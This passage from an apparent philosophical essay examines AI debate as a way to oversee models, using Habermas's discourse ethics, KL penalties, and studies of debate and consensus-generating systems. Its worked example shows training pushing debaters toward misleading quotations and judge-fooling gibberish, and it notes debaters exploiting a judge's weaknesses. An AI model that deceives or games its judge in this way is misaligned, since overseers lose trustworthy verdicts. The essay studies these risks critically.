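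The code is a convention in David Lewis's sense, since it is arbitrary and works only if both players follow it. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that even a single person can have conventions, which coordinate her past and future selves, and copies of one model may be a similar case. But the code is poor evidence that pure competition can produce a language. The researchers kept tied deals, which made agreement valuable in itself and probably gave the copies the common interest that their code served. Liao and colleagues attribute the failure to the small number of deals the model had to learn from.

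### The penalty for departing from the original model

Instead of freezing a partner, researchers often use a penalty to keep a model's language close to human writing. Let *p*₀(*y*) be the probability that the original model would make statement *y*, *p*(*y*) the probability that the trained model makes it, and *R*(*y*) its expected reward. Training then maximises the average of

*R*(*y*) − *β* log(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)).

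The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the original, and *β* sets the price of moving. The best the model can do is to make each statement with a probability proportional to

*p*₀(*y*) × e^(*R*(*y*)/*β*).

So a statement becomes more likely if it wins more often, but it starts from the probability it had in the original model.

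In the bridge debate, the misleading quotation had an expected reward of +0.4 and the fair summary +0.2. Suppose the original model would choose the summary 90% of the time and the quotation almost 10%. Suppose also that some string of gibberish would fool the judge every time, for a reward of +1, but that the original model would produce it only once in a billion attempts. With *β* at 0.1, the trained model would use the gibberish in about two of every million debates and the misleading quotation in 45% of debates. With *β* at 0.05, it would use the quotation in 86%.

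The penalty therefore preserves wording much more than honesty, because it doesn't depend on whether a statement is true. Gibberish is penalized heavily because the original model hardly ever produced it, but a misleading quotation can draw little penalty because it consists of normal words in a normal order.

The penalty can still protect honesty to some extent. Lewis and colleagues point out that a deceptive message is likely to have low probability under their imitation model, because the people it imitated were generally honest. If the original debater would almost never call an access road a bridge, the penalty discourages that lie too. But it would equally protect a bad habit. A debater that began by quoting selectively half the time would be penalized for becoming more candid.

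### What keeps the debaters intelligible

Debaters may also keep speaking a language people understand because each has to persuade a judge who speaks it. On this view, the contest between the debaters is zero-sum, but the communication between each debater and the judge is not. This fits Noukhovitch and colleagues' finding that communication requires both sides to benefit, because a debater and the judge can both gain when the judge understands a sound argument.

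But each debater benefits if the judge understands its own case and misunderstands the other's, so it would be misleading to say that they share an interest in being understood. If she understood neither case, the debater with the weaker one would probably be better off than if she understood both.

Each debater also shares fewer interests with the judge than David Lewis's account of convention requires. The debater with the false answer needs her to understand "the photos show the bridge", but it doesn't need the statement to be true. It therefore has a reason to maintain a common vocabulary but not to be truthful, which is roughly the combination Lewis and colleagues found in their negotiators.

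Two debaters and a judge who started with no shared language probably couldn't develop assertions that the judge had to take on trust, since she would have no reason to listen to them. They seem more likely to develop a way of pointing to evidence, such as a symbol that sends the judge to line 212 of a file. A debater whose case depends on that line wants her to read it, and she wants to read it if it helps her decide correctly. Even a debater trying to mislead her has to use the symbol in the same way, because sending her to a line other than the one it wanted her to read would waste its turn. A convention for pointing to evidence might therefore survive even among debaters who had no reason to follow a convention of truthfulness.

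The judge can keep the debaters' English stable only if its own English doesn't change. The fixed judge in the Google DeepMind experiment had much the same role as the frozen partner in *Deal or No Deal?*, though the debaters could still learn its weaknesses. If the judge also learned from the debates, all three models might drift together into usage that no outsider could follow. One could test this by removing the penalty and training one set of debaters with a fixed judge and another with a judge that learns alongside them. If the language drifted only with the learning judge, that would show that the fixed judge had kept it stable.

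### Learning and meaning

*Game theory, cheap talk and post‐truth politics* (Amadae, 2018) contrasts two explanations of why people tell the truth. David Lewis and the game theorists hold that people signal truthfully when their interests are aligned and may deceive when they aren't. Habermas, John Searle and Paul Grice hold that communicating already involves a commitment to truthfulness. Amadae prefers the second view and argues that manipulation can work only by exploiting conventions that presume truthful use.

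The experiments fit the first view at least as well. Cao's prosocial agents developed useful signals because they shared a reward, and nothing suggests that either was committed to anything. If the reward had changed, further training would presumably have changed the signals too. Communication required a common interest, which is a weaker requirement than Habermas's search for agreement. Two smugglers who signal each other with lamps have a common interest, but they need not care whether either could justify what they signal.

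Habermas could answer that such signals are not yet speech. One prosocial agent may have used the string "6, 6, 6, 4, 7, 4" to tell its partner something about what it wanted, but the partner couldn't ask whether this was sincere or demand a reason. That is a fair reply to the cooperating agents' success, but it also means he can't count the competing agents' failure in his favour, because what they failed to develop was not speech in his sense either.

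The parasitism thesis is also mainly about what strategic speech is, not how anyone learns it. Counterfeit banknotes can exist only if genuine ones exist or once did. Studying how forgers learn to engrave would neither confirm nor refute this, even if one had taught himself without ever handling real money. Similarly, if competing agents did invent a language, Habermas could say that they had been treating each other's statements as open to challenge all along, whatever their rewards. His thesis is therefore hard to refute by experiment, but it also predicts very little about what training will do to a debater.

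His 1996 position is easier to refute because it includes a claim about the past, that openly strategic speakers rely on a language they learned by using it communicatively. Experiments with today's debaters can't test this claim, since those debaters all learned from human writing. A test would need debaters and a judge that had never seen human language and had met only in contests. If they progressed from pointing at evidence to giving and disputing reasons, agents could argue to win without ever having used language communicatively.

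## What changes when the question is about values?

When a debate is about values, there may be nothing outside it that could show the verdict is wrong. In the bridge inquiry, by contrast, the engineer either knew about the crack or didn't, so the judge can be wrong, and a document found next year might prove it. Habermas thought that a moral norm is right only if everyone it affects could accept it in a reasonable discussion. On his account, a judge's verdict after hearing two advocates can't replace that discussion.

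### Truth and rightness

Habermas stopped defining truth by ideal agreement, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still defined moral rightness that way. A norm has no independent object to match, and its rightness consists in deserving everyone's recognition.

Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, traces the difference to what the two kinds of claim are about. Statements of fact concern a world that exists independently of our descriptions, whereas norms concern relationships that people regard as legitimate, so people's beliefs and intentions are part of the subject matter. Geologists' agreement on the age of a rock is evidence of its age, but they may all be wrong. When everyone affected by a rule accepts it after a reasonable discussion, however, their acceptance helps to make the rule valid. He didn't think this made morality arbitrary, because people can't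 decide at will what counts as arguing fairly. For example, a council that silenced half the town wouldn't make a rule right by agreeing on it.

He stated this view in two principles. The discourse principle holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a discussion about what to do. That discussion has to meet his presuppositions about inclusion, equal voice, honesty and freedom from coercion. The universalization principle is a test for moral norms. People have to consider the foreseeable consequences and side effects of everyone following the norm, and whether all those affected could jointly and freely accept them, given each person's interests and values. For example, a hospital that wants to admit patients in order of arrival has to consider how this would affect people who live an hour's drive away.

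For questions about values, too, acceptance means being convinced by reasons. If two families claimed the same hospital bed and one gave up its claim in return for money, neither would have shown the other whose claim was stronger.

Kant thought that a conscientious person could test a moral rule alone, by imagining everyone else's position. Habermas insisted on a real discussion, partly because people may have to revise how they describe themselves and each other, which nobody can fully do for them. The judge in an AI debate is closer to Kant's thinker, because she hears both debaters but decides alone what other people could accept.

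### The last intensive-care bed

Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed left and two patients need it. A 71-year-old retired teacher arrived first and has a 50% chance of surviving if she gets the bed. A 38-year-old bus driver arrived two hours later and has a 70% chance. Neither is likely to survive without it. One debater argues for the teacher and the other for the driver, and a hospital administrator judges the debate.

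Part of this dispute is factual. If the driver's debater puts his chances of survival at 90%, its opponent can show the administrator the medical file, and the refutation rate has its usual meaning. But suppose the debaters agree on all the facts. One argues that the hospital should save whoever is more likely to live, and the other that every patient has an equal claim, so the first to arrive should get the bed. Nobody can work out how often the administrator would reject the false answer without knowing which of the two is false.

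Suppose 100 administrators hear this debate and 70 vote for the driver. Someone who thinks the driver should get the bed will calculate a refutation rate of 0.7, and someone who thinks the teacher should get it will calculate 0.3. More votes wouldn't settle their disagreement. If either choice is permissible, neither debater gave a false answer, so there is no refutation rate to calculate.

Training could go ahead anyway, because the reward requires only a vote. If the debaters could choose their own answers, arguing for the driver against an opponent who argued for the teacher would earn 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 on average. Both copies of the model would learn to argue for the driver. The 30 administrators who would have voted for the teacher would never hear her case, and a divided opinion would look unanimous. In a factual debate, the same process helpfully removes mistakes when the majority is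 right, but here it may only remove the minority's view.

Habermas's theory allows an answer to be wrong, since people may propose a norm that some of those affected couldn't reasonably accept. So the refutation rate has a meaning in principle, but measuring it would require the discussion that the debate was supposed to replace.

That discussion would also be hard to hold, because the teacher may be unconscious and nobody knows who will need the next bed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the fate of a comatose patient as an example of a decision that can't include everyone it affects. It concludes that people must often settle for a partial justification, which hasn't convinced everyone but which reasonable people in a limited discussion haven't defeated. This is a considerable concession to AI debate, which is also a limited discussion. A discussion that included the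 teacher's daughter would still have an advantage, because she might know that her mother would refuse a ventilator, which the debaters could raise only if someone had written it down.

Habermas also distinguished justifying a rule from applying it. If the hospital had already adopted a rule after a public discussion, the debaters could argue about which patient it favours. Their answers could be wrong, because the rule has a wording and a purpose, so the refutation rate would again have a fairly clear meaning. Debate seems better suited to this question than to whether the rule is right, though even there it could help a medical ethics committee find objections before its members talk to patients and families.

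### Could a debater refute a false moral claim?

A moral realist would deny that values are a special case. On this view there is a fact about who should get the bed, and 100 administrators can be as wrong about it as they can about a crack in a bridge. Debaters can also refute false moral claims in the same way as other false claims. Suppose the driver's debater says that a hospital must always prefer the patient with the better chance of survival. Its opponent can ask whether doctors should then remove a patient from a bed whenever someone with slightly better odds arrives. If the driver's debater rejects this consequence, it has to change its principle.

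This is a real refutation, and it doesn't depend on realism. Heath (1998), in *What is a Validity Claim?*, complains that Habermas never defined validity claims precisely and said only that rightness and sincerity are analogous to truth. He argues that the analogy holds only if, among other things, rightness plays the same role in a suitable logic that truth plays in ordinary logic. Valid arguments from right norms would then lead only to right norms, so a debater could attack a principle through its consequences. But the driver's debater could also accept that doctors should move patients out of their beds. Its position would be harsh but consistent, and logic alone wouldn't show that it was false.

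Another problem for the realist is that a refutation rate may exist without anyone being able to measure it. Researchers can measure how often judges reject false answers about a short story because they know the right answers. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, point out that ethics has no comparable rule-based check. Testing judges on moral questions that hardly anyone disputes, such as whether a hospital may auction its last bed, would provide little evidence of how they would do on disputed ones, because most judges would know the answer before the debate began.

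An anti-realist can give up the refutation rate and still defend debate. On this view, a debate shows what this judge would accept after hearing both sides, which may be worth knowing. The administrator has to decide tonight, and she will probably decide more carefully if someone has made the best case for the patient she was inclined to turn away. But her considered opinion is still only hers, and the teacher's family could ask why it should bind them. The answer would have to appeal to her position at the hospital or to a rule they had reason to accept.

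This reply also assumes that there is a single answer the judge would accept after hearing both sides. If her answer depended on who spoke first, the outcome of the debate would partly reflect the speaking order. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, found such order effects among models that were trying to agree. They took 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing the posts that divided its users most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then discussed who was to blame. The models were instructed to prioritize finding the correct verdict, so none of them was arguing to win.

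When two models answered at the same time and then read each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in only 3.1% of its disputes with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while Claude and Gemini revised theirs in 28% to 41% of disputes. But when the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 tended to follow the verdicts it had just read, so how readily it seemed to yield depended on the format. These models are old by now, and they were taking part in the discussion, so the result doesn't show how much order would affect a separate judge.

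Sachdeva and van Nuenen also compared the values the models appealed to, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. When models that had disagreed reached the same verdict, the overlap between their values rose by 30% to 60%. When they never agreed, it rose by only 6% to 17%. Habermas would presumably find this growing overlap more interesting than agreement on the verdict alone, because it suggests the models' reasons converged too. But a model can pick up another's vocabulary along with its verdict, so the overlap doesn't show that the reasons produced the agreement.

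### Disputed facts and disputed values

People can disagree bitterly about a question that has a factual answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, including one that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Experts had already checked each claim against scientific articles. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. They questioned either two copies of GPT-4o that argued for opposite answers or a single consultant. The table shows how often the judges were right before and after the questioning.

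| Judges' earlier views | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was clear for the mainstream judges, but for the sceptical ones the difference of 4.7 points could be due to chance (*p* = 0.2). Much of the benefit for mainstream judges came from keeping correct beliefs. They abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

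Rahman and colleagues' results are encouraging evidence that strong opinions don't prevent judges from learning from a debate. But the researchers could measure judges' accuracy only because someone else had established which claims were true. The results don't extend to a question such as whether a government should require masks, even though the same people might argue about it just as fiercely. Someone could accept every finding about masks and still oppose a requirement because of how much they value personal freedom.

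De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, came closer to training a model to win arguments about values. They drew 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to confirm that in each one a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight answers to a dilemma from an assigned standpoint, such as utilitarianism. The model then compared the answers in pairs by how well they were argued, and training reinforced the winners. The researchers hoped that training the model to argue better would also improve its judgment.

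| How often the model did this | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with the narrator from both sides of a dispute | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted a user's questionable framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the accepted moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and used words such as "must" and "should" more often, but its judgment didn't improve. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to start from whatever premise the user supplies. This would be dangerous in the hospital, where a question such as "Why should a 71-year-old take a young man's bed?" assumes the bed is his.

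However, the experiment isn't a fair test of AI debate. All eight answers argued from the same standpoint and none could reply to another, so the model had no opponent with a reason to attack a false premise. The researchers also trained only one size of model, once in each configuration. They acknowledge that their measures of good judgment also involve values, since someone had to decide which moral of a fable was correct and which framings a model ought to resist. The logic program was neutral and could prove, for example, that one bed won't hold two patients, but it couldn't show which duty mattered more.

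### Rewarding endorsement instead of victory

If rightness depends on what people could accept, it might seem better to reward a system for gaining their acceptance than for winning. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind built such a system, the Habermas Machine, which writes statements that a group with different opinions will endorse.

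In a typical session, five people each write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible statements for the group. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses these rankings to simulate an election in which everyone's vote counts equally. The participants then rank the most successful drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The system revises it in response, and they vote again.

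Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators, who were not professionals but earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Their own positions also moved closer together. In one large sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't increase when people only read and rated each other's opinions. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

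Unlike a debater, the machine can succeed without anyone else failing. Everyone in the group can endorse the same statement, so the algebra showing that two debaters have nothing to agree on doesn't apply. But its training still rewards it for other people's decision to endorse a statement, whatever their reasons. A statement that hospitals should "treat every patient with dignity and allocate beds fairly" might win everyone's approval without helping anyone choose between the teacher and the driver. By the definition used for debaters, the machine acts strategically towards the group, though its aim is open and perhaps benign. Rewarding it for the group's endorsement instead of a judge's vote doesn't by itself make it communicative.

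Some evidence suggests that reasons may still convince the participants. Tessler and colleagues compared a version of the machine that read people's criticisms with one that ignored them. Groups preferred the statements that took the criticisms into account, so the content of their objections evidently mattered. The revised statements also gave minority opinions a weight of about 36%, although only 29% of members held them. However, 96% of the statements fell between the members' original positions, which looks more like compromise than conviction. Habermas distinguished the two, although he accepted fair compromise in politics when people's interests conflict.

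The participants also couldn't address each other. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine confines people to a private space and reduces their part to producing and rating opinions. If one participant wrote that old people have "had their turn", another could criticise a group statement that repeated the idea, but couldn't ask the writer what they meant. In Habermas's terms, nobody had to defend a validity claim to the person who disputed it.

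Volpe also questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator can produce. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus and regarded consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discussion. This is hard to reconcile with Habermas's statement that people who argue share the goal of agreement from the outset. A simpler version of Volpe's worry still holds, though. People in a discussion want an agreement that the reasons support and should go on disagreeing if the reasons don't support one, but a system that scores endorsement has no such stopping point. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* adds that the designers both aimed for convergence and measured success by it, so the experiment could hardly have found that a group was better off divided.

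Tessler and colleagues answer part of this objection by pointing out that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, and that the group may then have common ground without sharing a single view. A statement such as "Most of us would give the bed to the driver, but two of us think that patients should not lose their place because of their age" could be more useful to the hospital than a vaguer one that everyone liked better.

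They also acknowledge that the machine doesn't check facts. If everyone in the group wrongly believed that the teacher had almost no chance of surviving, the machine could write a popular statement based on that mistake. A debater arguing for the teacher would have a reason to produce her medical file, so debate could test the factual claims before the group considers a rule. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the machine's statements as proposals that people can criticise, refine and reject. On Habermas's account, people would still need to discuss a proposed rule for the hospital in this way, even if the system had correctly predicted how many of them would endorse it.
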